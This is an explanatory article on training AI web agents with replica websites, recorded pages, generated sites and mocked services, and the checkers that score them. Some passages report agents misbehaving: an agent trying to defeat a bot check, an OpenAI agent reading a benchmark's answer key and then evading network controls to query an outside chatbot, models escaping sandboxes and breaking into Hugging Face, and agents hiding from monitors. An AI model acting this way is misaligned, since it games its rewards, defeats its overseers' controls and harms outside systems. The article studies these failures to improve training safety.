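# Website Replicas and Mocked Services in Place of the Live Internet in AI Agent Training

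## Why agents are trained on copies of the web

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It receives a task, looks at a web page or calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses its next step. By repeating this loop, an agent can look up train times, post to a forum or fill a shopping basket. Agents learn these tasks largely through practice, and much of that practice happens on stand-ins for the internet, called copies, that the developer controls. A copy may be a rebuilt online shop with its own stock and customers, a store of saved pages, or a program that answers requests in the format a payment company would use.

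On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its agents practise in what the company calls an "offline world", which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as indexed and cached web material.

### Learning from scored attempts

Developers train agents on these copies using reinforcement learning. A developer writes a task for the agent to attempt. In a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain give the example of a clone of the holiday-rental site Airbnb, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for certain dates. An episode is one attempt, which runs from the starting page until the agent gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A checker then scores the episode, and the score is the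 agent's reward. The checker can be a few lines of code that compare the agent's answer with the right one, or a second language model that grades the attempt.

Training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that in similar situations the moves from well-scored episodes become slightly more likely and the moves from badly scored ones slightly less likely. The agent's tendencies at any given moment are called its policy, and training changes that policy in many small steps. Nobody shows the agent which buttons to press. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* that the team gives the model its tools, and then they "lock it in a room, and it experiments".

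Suppose the agent attempts the Airbnb task eight times. Twice it sorts the listings by price and finds the right flat, and six times it picks the first listing on the page and fails. Training then makes the model more likely to sort by price. If all eight attempts had failed, there would be no successes to compare with the failures, and the model would learn nothing from the task. Barber and Denain explain that algorithms such as GRPO work by this kind of comparison, which is why some of the people they interviewed at labs and start-ups wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

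An agent's attempts at a task have to start from the same state, or comparing them will pick up differences between starting points as well as differences between the agent's choices. The score also has to be right, because the update strengthens whatever came before a high score, including a lucky guess or a trick. Simpler training methods also need accurate scores. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) keep only the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them, so a failed attempt that the checker wrongly passes becomes an example to follow.

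### One purchase on the live web

Suppose a developer asks an agent to use a real online shop to buy the cheapest black kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and send it to the address on the account.

Prices and stock on live shopping sites change, so a task's stored answer can become wrong. For example, a developer might write a task to buy the cheapest kettle that meets certain requirements, and store the name of Monday's cheapest kettle as the right answer. If that kettle has sold out by Thursday, or another is on sale for less, the checker marks a correct purchase as a failure. The training update then discourages the behavior it should reinforce.

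Researchers who test agents on live sites repeatedly find that tasks go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent that works from images of web pages, sorted 100 public tasks by outcome and found 13 in which the stored answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity in question. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years because rooms can no longer be booked for dates such as December 2023. Upkeep can keep a test usable despite some changes like these, but training tolerates less change. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), which describes twelve applications rebuilt for training agents, points out that training runs the same task thousands of times and needs the same environment each time.

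Many sites try to keep automated visitors out, so an agent may never reach the page it needs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) names Amazon among the sites that sometimes show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle for telling people from programs) or deny access when they suspect a bot. Barber and Denain add that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool.

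Some teams find much more of the web blocked by these barriers than others do. *Back to Basics* took 300 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a public test set that runs on live sites, and excluded 20. Those 20 were on nine sites where at least half of the attempts had ended at a barrier. Chae and colleagues started from the same 300 tasks and dropped 80. Different networks, dates and exclusion rules probably account for the gap. Because of it, two success rates "on Online-Mind2Web" may describe rather different tests. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of how agents cope with changing websites, predicts that anti-bot measures will get stricter.

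In training, a barrier such as a bot check can reinforce bad behaviour as well as waste an episode. *ClawBench* (2026) includes the record of an agent told to apply for a flat on Zillow, an American property site. The agent recognised the bot check, tried to get through it by simulating touches and mouse clicks, and failed. It then went to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and stopped. This rightly counted as a failure, because the instructions named Zillow. But a laxer checker that gave some credit for any search of rental listings would have rewarded the agent for switching sites. And if the simulated clicks had worked, training would have made attacks on bot checks more likely.

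A developer cannot reset a real shop between an agent's attempts at a task. Suppose the agent buys the right kettle and the developer wants 63 more attempts. The account now holds an order, the bank card has been charged, the shop has one kettle fewer, and its front page may suggest different goods, so the next attempt starts from a different state. For testing, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* requires that side effects from one run never persist into the next.

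Sixty-four attempts to buy a kettle on a live site could also produce sixty-four real orders. A seller would have to pack them all, and some would go to the wrong address because a half-trained agent makes many mistakes. Chae and colleagues list interference with other users and breaches of a site's rules among their reasons for leaving the live web. Interference gets worse with scale. The Decoder reports that OpenAI can train agents across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, and that so many simultaneous visitors would burden most websites even if each behaved well. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had disrupted an Australian government website earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*.

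The last difficulty is checking whether the purchase went through correctly. The agent sees a confirmation page, but the record of which model was ordered and where it will be sent is in the shop's database, which the developer cannot access. The developer can have a second language model judge from the screen, but such judges make mistakes. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind in which an agent could pass without finding the recipe page it was supposed to find, because the page it reached contained something that looked relevant.

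On a copy, the developer owns the database, so the checker can read it directly. This is called a state check. Microsoft Research grades tasks that change something by comparing the database before and after the episode, so an agent that reports closing a support ticket scores nothing unless the ticket's record changed. In the kettle task, the checker would likewise look for one new order with the right item and address.

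### Four kinds of copy

A replica is a working copy of a website that runs on the trainer's own server with its own database. The five sites of WebArena, a widely used test set, are replicas, including a shop. When an agent buys a kettle there, it creates an order, and a reset deletes that order before the next episode.

A snapshot is a set of recorded responses from a real website, which software replays when the agent makes the same requests. Snapshots work better for looking up products than for buying them, because the software has no response to replay for an order that wasn't recorded. OpenAI's offline world is at least partly a snapshot.

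A generated site is a working website that a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) has built, either modeled on a real site or invented. Chae and colleagues' system, VeriEnv, trains agents on such sites, and Google tests its browsing agent on them.

A mocked service is a program that answers the same calls as a company's real API, the interface through which other programs place orders or send messages, without ever contacting the company. It usually has no web pages. If an agent orders a kettle in the correct format, the service returns an order number, but no real order is placed.

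In practice, one site can mix these kinds. EchoStay, one of Microsoft Research's generated sites, holds real listings from a public collection of Airbnb data. A replica is not necessarily sealed, because it can run on a machine that still has internet access. An environment counts as sealed only if it has no route to the public internet.

### Actions that reach beyond the task

The kettle example explains why developers began to train agents on copies. In 2026 another reason became prominent. Training reinforces whatever leads to reward, and sometimes that means using something the task did not supply, such as a stored answer key or a stranger's computer. An action that seeks such a thing is an outward action. What a copy can do about an outward action depends largely on how far the action gets.

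Some outward actions go beyond the task but stay inside the copy. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training had to identify a person from clues about a blog post, with a stored copy of the web to search. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that when the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed that the question came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard searches. It then downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script and looked through them for the answer. Those files were in the stored copy, so the agent had no barrier to cross. Barber and Denain's interviewees worry about a similar problem in programming tasks, where an agent that should fix a bug looks up a later version of the code in which someone has already fixed it.

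Other outward actions take the agent out of the sandbox, the walled-off machine in which its browser and code run. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill exploited a software flaw to escape an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. When OpenAI later set teams of agents to attack its own training systems, they escaped from virtual machines but found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the company's monitors, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Because those agents had been told to break out, their escape is evidence that ways out existed, but we can infer little from it about how often an ordinary agent would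 look for one.

When an agent's actions reach the public internet, they touch other people's systems. The September search agent got there after the benchmark files hadn't helped, by finding a gap in the network controls and sending questions to an outside chatbot. A model can also reach the public internet without trying to. OpenAI describes hacking exercises in which an outside testing firm, Irregular, instructed models to attack a simulated environment. The models believed they had no internet access because the testers had told them so. Someone had left the environment connected by mistake, and in one exercise the fictional target's name matched a real domain.

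A sealed copy of the web prevents an agent from gaining anything from an outside chatbot, as long as it stays sealed. It does not remove benchmark answers already in the stored pages. It is therefore unclear whether copies remove the reward for outward actions or only limit it. The September case makes this question harder because OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised the agent's behaviour in that run, and the agent behaved that way anyway.

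Training on copies also sacrifices some realism and can make agents less skilled. Microsoft Research describes the exchange as "a little surface realism for a world we fully control". When the same team trained a model on shallow and deep versions of the same sites, the model got worse on the shallow ones and better on the deep ones. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) concludes that synthetic sites teach something useful only if an agent can complete the tasks and the site's records stay consistent. Many copies apparently fall short. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that what everyone does is "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let a model write the site and hardly check it. OpenAI holds that the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluation still requires it.

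## Hand-built copies of shopping, forum and code-hosting sites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built WebArena (2023), the best-known set of replica websites, to test agents. They decided which kinds of site to copy by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. Four kinds stood out: online shops, forums, sites where programmers share code, and the admin systems that staff use to run an online shop. They added a map and an offline encyclopedia because people often look things up elsewhere in the middle of a task.

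### What WebArena runs on

Zhou and colleagues built their sites largely from open-source software of the kind that working websites use, and filled most of them with data from real sites.

| Part | Software | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Shop ("OneStopShop") | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products in over 300 categories, with prices, images and reviews |
| Shop admin panel | Magento's admin portal | Magento's official sample data |
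| Forum | Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit | 95 boards, 127,390 posts, 661,781 users |
| Code host | GitLab | 300 code repositories, over 1,000 accounts |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |
| Encyclopedia | Kiwix, which serves Wikipedia offline | English Wikipedia as of May 2023 |

Some of the product data came from WebShop, an earlier simulated shop stocked with Amazon products. For the forum, the group sampled posts from Reddit's 50 most popular boards and then picked more boards by hand, many of them about northeastern cities. The map covers only that region because of storage limits, so these boards make it possible to write tasks that require both the forum and the map.

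The agent starts every episode logged in. The shop customer has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and the forum user has a long record of posts and comments. A task can therefore require the agent to find out when the customer last bought shampoo, which it can do only by reading through old orders.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that holds the site's code, database and everything else it needs to run. Starting the image produces a running copy, called a container. To reset a site, the tester deletes the container and starts a new one from the same image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Many tasks only look up information, so the tester can skip the reset after them.

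The replicas take some effort to host. The original GitLab image alone exceeds 100 GB, according to *WebArena-Verified*, the documentation for a corrected release of WebArena by the business-software company ServiceNow. In February 2026 ServiceNow published images up to 92% smaller, according to its *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. Parts of a replica can also become unavailable over time. *Web$hell* (2026), which tests a new way for agents to reach websites, left out 23 of WebArena's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia files would not download.

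### One task from instruction to checker

One WebArena task tells the agent to ask on the forum "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent sees a text version of the current page with a number on each button, link and text box, and it uses these numbers to act, for example by clicking element 1582. A successful agent would find the New York board, open the form for a new post, write the question and submit it. Postmill then stores the post in its database, as it would on a live forum. The original tests allowed 30 steps and stopped an agent early if it repeated the same action more than three times on the same page.

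A small program called a locator then takes the address of the newest post from the final state, opens that page and extracts the text. A second program checks for stored keywords, "/f/nyc" in the address and "a car in NYC" in the text. The episode scores one if both match and zero otherwise. Formally, the reward is a function r(a, s), where a is the whole sequence of the agent's actions and s is the whole sequence of states the sites passed through. In this task, an agent that typed the board's address directly would score the same as one that browsed to it.

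A post on that board offering to sell "a car in NYC" would also pass. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues required the full phrase "whether I need a car in NYC", which would have failed an agent that asked "Do I need a car in NYC?" A stricter keyword check lets fewer wrong posts through but rejects more good ones.

Tasks that ask for information use three kinds of comparison. If there is only one sensible form of answer, such as a customer's name, the answer must match the stored one exactly. If the wording may vary, the answer only has to include the stored text, so a reply to "find the customer with this phone number" passes if the right name and email address appear anywhere in it. If the format varies too much, GPT-4 judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as one that asks for the shop's contact number, which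 the site doesn't list. The agent should answer that the number is not available.

### Scores in 2023 and since

The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the 812 tasks, compared with 10.59% in the earlier version of the paper. Its prompt left out an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done and scored 11.70%.

Five computer science students tried one WebArena task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24% of them. Zhou and colleagues traced half of the failures to misread instructions, partial answers and unfinished work, so human error accounts for at least as much of the shortfall as broken tasks do. *WebATLAS* (2025), a study of agents with memory, therefore goes too far in citing the figure as evidence that many WebArena tasks cannot be performed.

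Scores have risen since then, but they are no longer directly comparable. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, with at most 25 steps each. In their best setting, the automatic checker accepted 51 runs (30.91%), while human reviewers found that 63 had succeeded (38.18%). Gan and colleagues do not present this as a leaderboard claim, and the step limit probably lowers the score.

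Other projects change the task list or the checker. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, uses a vote of five GPT-4.1 judges to decide whether an answer is right. *Web$hell* runs 789 tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) runs 581 tasks, each confined to a single site, and checks them with its own program.

### Faults in the checkers and the repairs

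Gan and colleagues counted the successful runs that the original checker marked as failures. Across four settings of GPT 5.5 they found 47, with 9 to 14 in each set of 165 runs, which lowered the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to a site that the final rule didn't detect, and runs that reached the right result but ended with an action the checker couldn't accept. The reviewers examined only runs that the checker had failed, so their correction can only raise a score and doesn't account for unsuccessful runs that the checker passed.

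ServiceNow describes a task that asks the agent to retrieve some data. The agent misunderstands, opens the right page and stops there. The original WebArena counted this as a success because it checked only which page the agent had reached. In training, such a reward would teach an agent to open the right page and report nothing.

ServiceNow's researchers reviewed all 812 tasks by hand and released the corrected set as WebArena Verified. Agents must now return a structured reply that states whether they retrieved something, changed something or only navigated, and how the attempt ended. The checker compares values by type, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. ServiceNow dropped the language-model judge and the rule that passed any answer containing the right text. For tasks that involve navigating or changing a site, the checker uses a recording of the browser's requests and the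 site's responses, and testers can rescore an old recording without running the sites.

*WebArena Verified*, the accompanying paper, reports about 11% fewer false failures on the one baseline agent it evaluated. The "Hard" subset has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in the documentation, so a score on it is ambiguous unless the version is specified.

Checking for browser requests can also miss successful runs. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* introduces Baya, an agent that can call a site's API instead of clicking through its pages. If Baya uses the API to put the requested post on the forum, the browser request that the checker looks for never occurs, so the checker does not count the run as a success. A check of the forum's database would accept the post whether it was made through the API or in a browser.

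### REAL's look-alikes of named sites

WebArena's shop is a generic online store, whereas *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides look-alikes of 11 particular sites: Omnizon for Amazon, Staynb for Airbnb, GoMail for Gmail, FlyUnified for United Airlines, and others for Uber, LinkedIn, DoorDash, Zillow, OpenTable, Upwork and Google Calendar. The sites are deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same result. Prices, stock, messages and even the date stay fixed, and some of the data is AI-generated. The developers removed logins and CAPTCHAs. Testers can introduce problems, such as slow responses or a ride request that finds no driver.

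REAL keeps each site's state in the localStorage of the agent's own browser rather than in a database on a server, so two agents using Staynb cannot see or affect each other's bookings. To reset a site, the agent's browser visits an address ending in "/clear". Garg and colleagues host the sites publicly, so users don't have to run them. However, agents need an internet connection to reach the hosted versions, so these are not sealed off from the internet.

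In one REAL task, the agent must find the place in London where the user last stayed, check that it has at least 4.5 stars, book it for 12 to 14 December and remind the landlord of the earlier visit. After a task that changes something, a state check compares the changes in the browser's store with a list of expected entries, and every entry must match exactly. For tasks that require finding information, a language model judges the written answer against a task-specific rubric. Tasks that combine the two give a reward only if both checks pass. REAL also lets agents run their own code inside the page, so an agent could in principle write the expected entries directly into the store.

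Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, completing 41.07% of the 112 tasks, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.39% and GPT-4o at 14.29%. All three models date from early 2025 or before, and their scores are a starting point, like GPT-4's on WebArena.

Copies that always work also don't expose agents to the failures they will meet on other sites, such as pages that don't load, so developers who want agents to handle these failures have to build them into the copy. In *WAREX*, Kara et al. simulated common website failures on WebArena and REAL, and success rates dropped significantly. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from such failures, and its error recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

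### What training needs beyond a benchmark

A test can run its tasks one after another on a single server and reset the sites in between. Training repeats each task so often that running the attempts one at a time takes very long. If they run at the same time on the same server, one attempt can change the site data that another depends on.

Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained agents by letting them act on web environments and giving them a reward of one or zero. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, report that this set-up let several agents use the same web server, and warn that such sharing can make training unstable. For example, one agent might have to report how much a customer has spent this year while another, logged in to the same account, buys a kettle. If the first agent correctly includes the kettle in its total, the checker marks the answer wrong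 because the stored answer does not include that purchase.

WebServ, a system by researchers at Northeastern University and Amazon, gives each agent its own server. This is inefficient under Docker, mainly because when a container changes part of a file in the shared image, Docker first copies the whole file, and a site's database files can be several gigabytes each. WebServ instead uses Incus, another program for running containers, on a file system that copies only the small block of data that has changed.

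Lu and colleagues measured both methods on WebArena's shop. A container started in 1.78 seconds with Incus and 8.96 seconds with Docker. Each container added 28 MiB of storage with Incus and 6.78 GiB with Docker, so 200 shops would need about 5.5 GiB instead of more than 1,300. Incus used slightly more memory, at 1.74 GiB per container against Docker's 1.63 GiB. According to an earlier version of the paper, the team started the containers one after another with the disk cache already warm, so the figures do not show how quickly 200 would start together.

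Some of the paper's claims go beyond its measurements, including "sub-second" start-up and a design that scales to thousands of parallel attempts on one machine. Elsewhere it gives a figure of over 200 containers. The test machine had 1,024 GiB of memory, which would hold fewer than 600 shops at 1.74 GiB each, so thousands of parallel copies would take several such machines. Even so, a few hundred separate shops on one computer is a large improvement on one shared shop.

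WebServ can also copy a container while it is running. A developer could let an agent work until it reaches a difficult choice, copy the shop, and try several continuations from that state.

How the agent sees the page also affects its score, even when the model's weights stay the same. WebServ shows the agent a shortened page that marks which elements it can click, and it waits until the site has finished loading before showing the next page. With this interface, GPT-4o solved 13 of the 30 GitLab tasks (43.3%), compared with 3 (10.0%) in the result that Lu and colleagues quote for the original WebArena interface.

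### Practising on the test sites

WebRL, which Qi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system that trained agents on the sites later used to test them. According to Lu and colleagues, it writes new practice tasks based on the agent's earlier attempts, so the practice develops along with the agent. Because new attempts were slow to produce, WebRL trained on attempts collected in advance. Its final test, WebArena-Lite, runs on the same WebArena sites.

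An agent can improve on such a test for several reasons. It may have become better at using websites in general. It may have learned where Magento's bestseller report is or what the forum's posting form looks like, which would help it little on another company's shop. Or it may have learned which answer formats the checker accepts. Gan and colleagues point out that developers commonly measure the gains from such training with the same automatic signals they used during development.

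Gan and colleagues also ran an experiment, designed for another purpose, that suggests how much it helps to know the sites. They gave GPT 5.5 written guides that explained, for example, which menu to open and which dates to enter to get the bestseller report, but didn't include the answers. With at most 25 steps, verified successes rose from 57 to 63 of 165. The guides helped on 20 tasks and hurt on 14, and the gain could easily be chance (p = 0.39). It is therefore unclear how much knowing the sites helps a strong model. A small model that has made thousands of attempts on them may gain more.

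WebServ's training results raise the same question. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, inside WebServ and tested it on 110 WebArena-Lite tasks from the shop, its admin panel and GitLab. Training raised the number it solved from 27 to 63, or 57.3%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working from a prompt alone, solved 50.0%. Learning the answer formats the checker accepts probably explains only a small part of Qwen's gain, since the checker wrongly failed GPT 5.5 on fewer than 9 tasks in every 100. But Qwen had practised on these kinds of site, while Claude had only instructions, so the comparison shows only that training on replicas works on those replicas. A fairer test of general skill would use sites the agent had not seen in training, or at least software other than Magento and GitLab.

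### The market in copied sites

AI companies that want more variety than WebArena offers can buy copies of other sites. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) describe companies that hire overseas developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, then sell the copies to AI labs. They write that a copied site often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds to develop ChatGPT agent, but they cite no contract or invoice for either figure. If "hundreds" means between 200 and 900, the total at that price would be between $4 million and $18 million.

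A lab pays for a site once and can reuse it to train later models. It also keeps the records of earlier attempts and uses them for further training. This reuse makes the price easier to justify, although sites written by coding agents don't need a team of developers.

Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling training environments of all kinds. Most have fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. The researchers believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen of them, often under exclusive contracts, and that OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. Google owns products such as Gmail and Maps, so it has little need to buy copies of them. It has also tightened limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy.

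Lawyers at United Airlines noticed an "almost perfect replica" of the company's website in the summer, according to the opening line of a December 2025 New York Times report on this trade by Cade Metz, as quoted in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites. The newsletter's summary names two start-ups that build such replicas, AGI and Plato. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) credits the Times with the story but reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft make the copies themselves. Google and Microsoft do build some practice sites of their own, but the account of start-ups selling to labs fits better with what SemiAnalysis reports.

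REAL has links to both start-ups. Several of its researchers, including Garg, work at The AGI Company, and one lists Plato as an affiliation. FlyUnified, its copy of United's site, may be the replica that the lawyers found, but neither the opening line nor the summary identifies it or mentions a lawsuit.

Garg and colleagues say they made the sites for scientific advancement under fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether a use is commercial, so a company that sells copies for $20,000 each would probably have a weaker defence than researchers who publish a free benchmark. WebArena avoids much of the problem because its software is open source, although its forum posts and product listings came from other people's sites.

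## Recorded web pages replayed offline

To get a replica, a developer has to set up or rebuild the site's software, or pay someone to do it. A snapshot takes less work because the developer only has to record the real site. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test set built from such recordings, and adding a site to it means recording one more visit.

### How record and replay works

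A browser loads a page by sending requests to the site's server. Each request has a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something such as a form), an address and sometimes a body, which holds the submitted text. The server's response may be the page's text, an image, a list of prices or a script that runs in the browser.

A recording tool saves each request and its response while a person or an agent uses the site. It stores the response under a key made from the request's method, address and body. During replay, the tool intercepts the browser's requests, builds their keys in the same way, and returns the matching responses without contacting the real site.

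The scripts on a replayed page still run, so menus open, sliders move and date pickers work, as long as they need nothing new from the server. Srivastava and colleagues use replayed pages for tasks of 1 to 20 actions, such as choosing a start date. In one task, the checker runs a line of code in the page to see whether a slider is set to 4.

### A flight search with a session token

Suppose the recorder searches for flights from Boston to Denver on 12 November. The browser requests an address containing from=BOS, to=DEN, date=2026-11-12 and session=7f3a. The last part is a session token, a code the site creates for each visit. The tool stores the list of flights under this address.

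During training, an agent opens the recorded page and makes the same search. The page's script creates a new token, c90e, so the address differs from the stored one by four characters. With exact matching, the agent gets an error even though the flights it needs are in the store. A date can cause the same problem if the page fills in today's date by default, because a replay one week later requests a different address.

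A developer can leave the parts of a request that change between sessions, such as the session token, out of the key used to find its recorded response. Two otherwise identical flight searches then match. But if the key also leaves out the date, an agent that searches for 13 November by mistake sees the flights for the 12th. If the task was to find the cheapest flight on the 12th, the agent reports the right price after the wrong search, and training reinforces the mistake.

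Dropping the token from the key can also cause errors, because a rule that works on one site may fail on another. Some sites send the cities and date in one request, then fetch the flights with a second request that contains only the token. Without the token, the second request has the same key for every search, so the agent may get the results of a different search.

### World of Bits and Mind2Web

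In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues used replay to train agents long before current language models. They paid crowdworkers to write tasks as questions and to demonstrate the answers on real websites with a keyboard and mouse. They stored the web traffic so agents could practise offline, including on forms, and trained the agents with both reinforcement learning and imitation of the demonstrations. The agents learned to complete a range of the tasks, which were simple by today's standards.

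*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) covered far more of the web but left out most of the interaction. The dataset has 2,350 tasks on 137 real sites, with a person's recorded actions for each task and a saved copy of the page at every step. A model sees one page, the task and the previous correct actions, and predicts which element to use and what to do with it. The model never carries out the action, and the next page it sees comes from the person's recording, whatever it predicted.

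Static page recordings work for imitation, but an agent can't learn to recover from a wrong click if it never sees what the click does. They also cause some good choices to be marked wrong. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a task fails as soon as the model chooses an unrecorded action, even one that would also have led to the goal. The largest model they trained chose correctly at 52.0% of steps on familiar sites, but got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks. The researchers also saved the full network traffic so that others could later build a working replay from it.

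### Weblica's recordings

*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple, 2026) automates the writing of matching rules. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that reads screenshots, first attempts a task on a real site while the browser-control program Playwright records all the traffic. The team then replays the recording and collects the requests that have no match. Software compares each of these with similar recorded requests to find the parts that changed between visits.

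The system uses these comparisons to write rules for each site that remove the changing parts from addresses, bodies and headers (the extra information that a browser attaches to a request). If a request still doesn't match a recorded one, the replay tool tries progressively looser matches. Requests to services that the page doesn't need, such as visitor analytics, get an invented reply.

The team tests each finished recording offline and keeps it only if the Qwen agent can complete the task on it. This produced about 15,600 recorded environments and tasks. The filter removes broken recordings, but it also removes tasks that the agent can't do, so the remaining tasks are probably easier than the original mix.

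### Weblica's generated sites

Kar and colleagues also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write 2,810 small websites for tasks that are hard to record, especially those in which an agent's changes have to last. Each prompt combined a skill, such as picking a date or filling in a form, with one of 1,160 kinds of site and one of 961 visual styles. When the prompts left out the kind of site and the visual style, the sites looked much alike.

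The team set aside 250 of these sites for testing and used 2,560 for training, with 44,227 tasks. In one task, the agent has to change a motocross rider's number from 42 to 77, rename the team and save. The sites have no server. They store changes in the browser's localStorage, as REAL's sites do.

Resets and actions take about 50 to 150 milliseconds on these sites, whereas an action took about 1.5 seconds before. Overall training is only 30 to 40% faster, presumably because the model's computation takes much of the time.

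### How Weblica trains and what it achieves

Kar and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model sees a screenshot and the page's address, and clicks by giving a screen position. The models first learned to imitate about 51,700 successful attempts by the larger Qwen agent. The team lists timeouts and outdated tasks among the causes of failed attempts, so it apparently collected these examples on live sites. Only the reinforcement learning that followed was fully offline.

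In each round of reinforcement learning, the model made four attempts at each of 256 tasks, with up to 25 actions per attempt. A round took about 28 minutes on eight Nvidia B200 chips. GPT-4o judged each attempt from its screenshots and actions, using a list of criteria for the task. It agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time, so the reward is less reliable than a state check.

The training method, Dr. GRPO, weights each attempt in the update by r − m, where r is the attempt's reward (1 for success, 0 for failure) and m is the average reward of its group of four. With one success in four, the successful attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The team kept only groups with mixed results, because in the others every weight is zero. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that leaves out the original's division by the spread of rewards in the group.

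The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model completed on three test sets of live websites, with one attempt of up to 30 steps per task.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on recordings | Trained on generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1 | 35.8 | 34.2 |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 |

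Both kinds of copy helped. Recordings did slightly better on shopping, but the 1.6-point gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Generated sites did better on the other two test sets. Their lead on Online-Mind2Web may come partly from the choice of skills, which the team listed by having GPT-5.2 study the Qwen agent's attempts at that test set's own tasks. This doesn't directly explain their lead on WebTailBench. The recorded tasks may also have been too easy to teach as much, since the Qwen agent had already solved them.

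Kar and colleagues describe a training set with 10,000 tasks from recorded pages and 10,000 from generated sites, but they found that mixing the two brought no further improvement. The headline scores for Weblica-8B are identical to those for generated sites alone on all three test sets, so its reinforcement learning probably didn't include the recordings. In *MintAct* (2026), a later Apple project, Gao, Tian and colleagues set up both kinds of environment but drew all 10,000 of their web tasks for reinforcement learning from generated sites. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, almost the same as Weblica-8B.

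Weblica-8B averages 35.6% over the three sets, lower than the 42.4% of MolmoWeb-8B, an open model that gets at least 100 steps. Kar and colleagues claim the lead by giving their model two attempts of 30 steps each, which raises its average to 47.6%. But that score counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeds, and a user with two different answers would still have to work out which was right.

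### What a recording leaves out

A recording has no working server behind it, so it can't keep track of what the agent changes. Suppose the recorder put a black kettle in a shop's basket. If an agent adds a red kettle instead, its request either matches no stored response or, with loose matching, returns the basket with the black one. There is also no database of orders for a state check to read, so the checker has to rely on the page in the browser, the agent's answer or a judge's opinion.

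An agent can also visit only the pages and states that were recorded. *World of Bits* and Weblica store single sessions, but much larger archives have the same problem. *TimeWarp* rejects the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages, for testing agents because they get errors whenever they reach a page or state that it hasn't saved. Some sites are hard to record. Srivastava and colleagues often couldn't archive sites that block robots or use Cloudflare, a service that filters out unwanted visitors.

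Recordings also become outdated. A stored flight page will list the same November flights next year, so the task's answer stays correct, but the agent practises on an old version of the site. To update the recording, the developer has to record the site again and check that the matching rules still work.

Srivastava and colleagues avoided some of these problems by keeping tasks short, but they too used generated pages for reinforcement learning. They took a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from stronger agents' attempts and trained it on 1,059 tasks on these pages. Its score on recordings of real sites rose from 48.3% to 52.3%.

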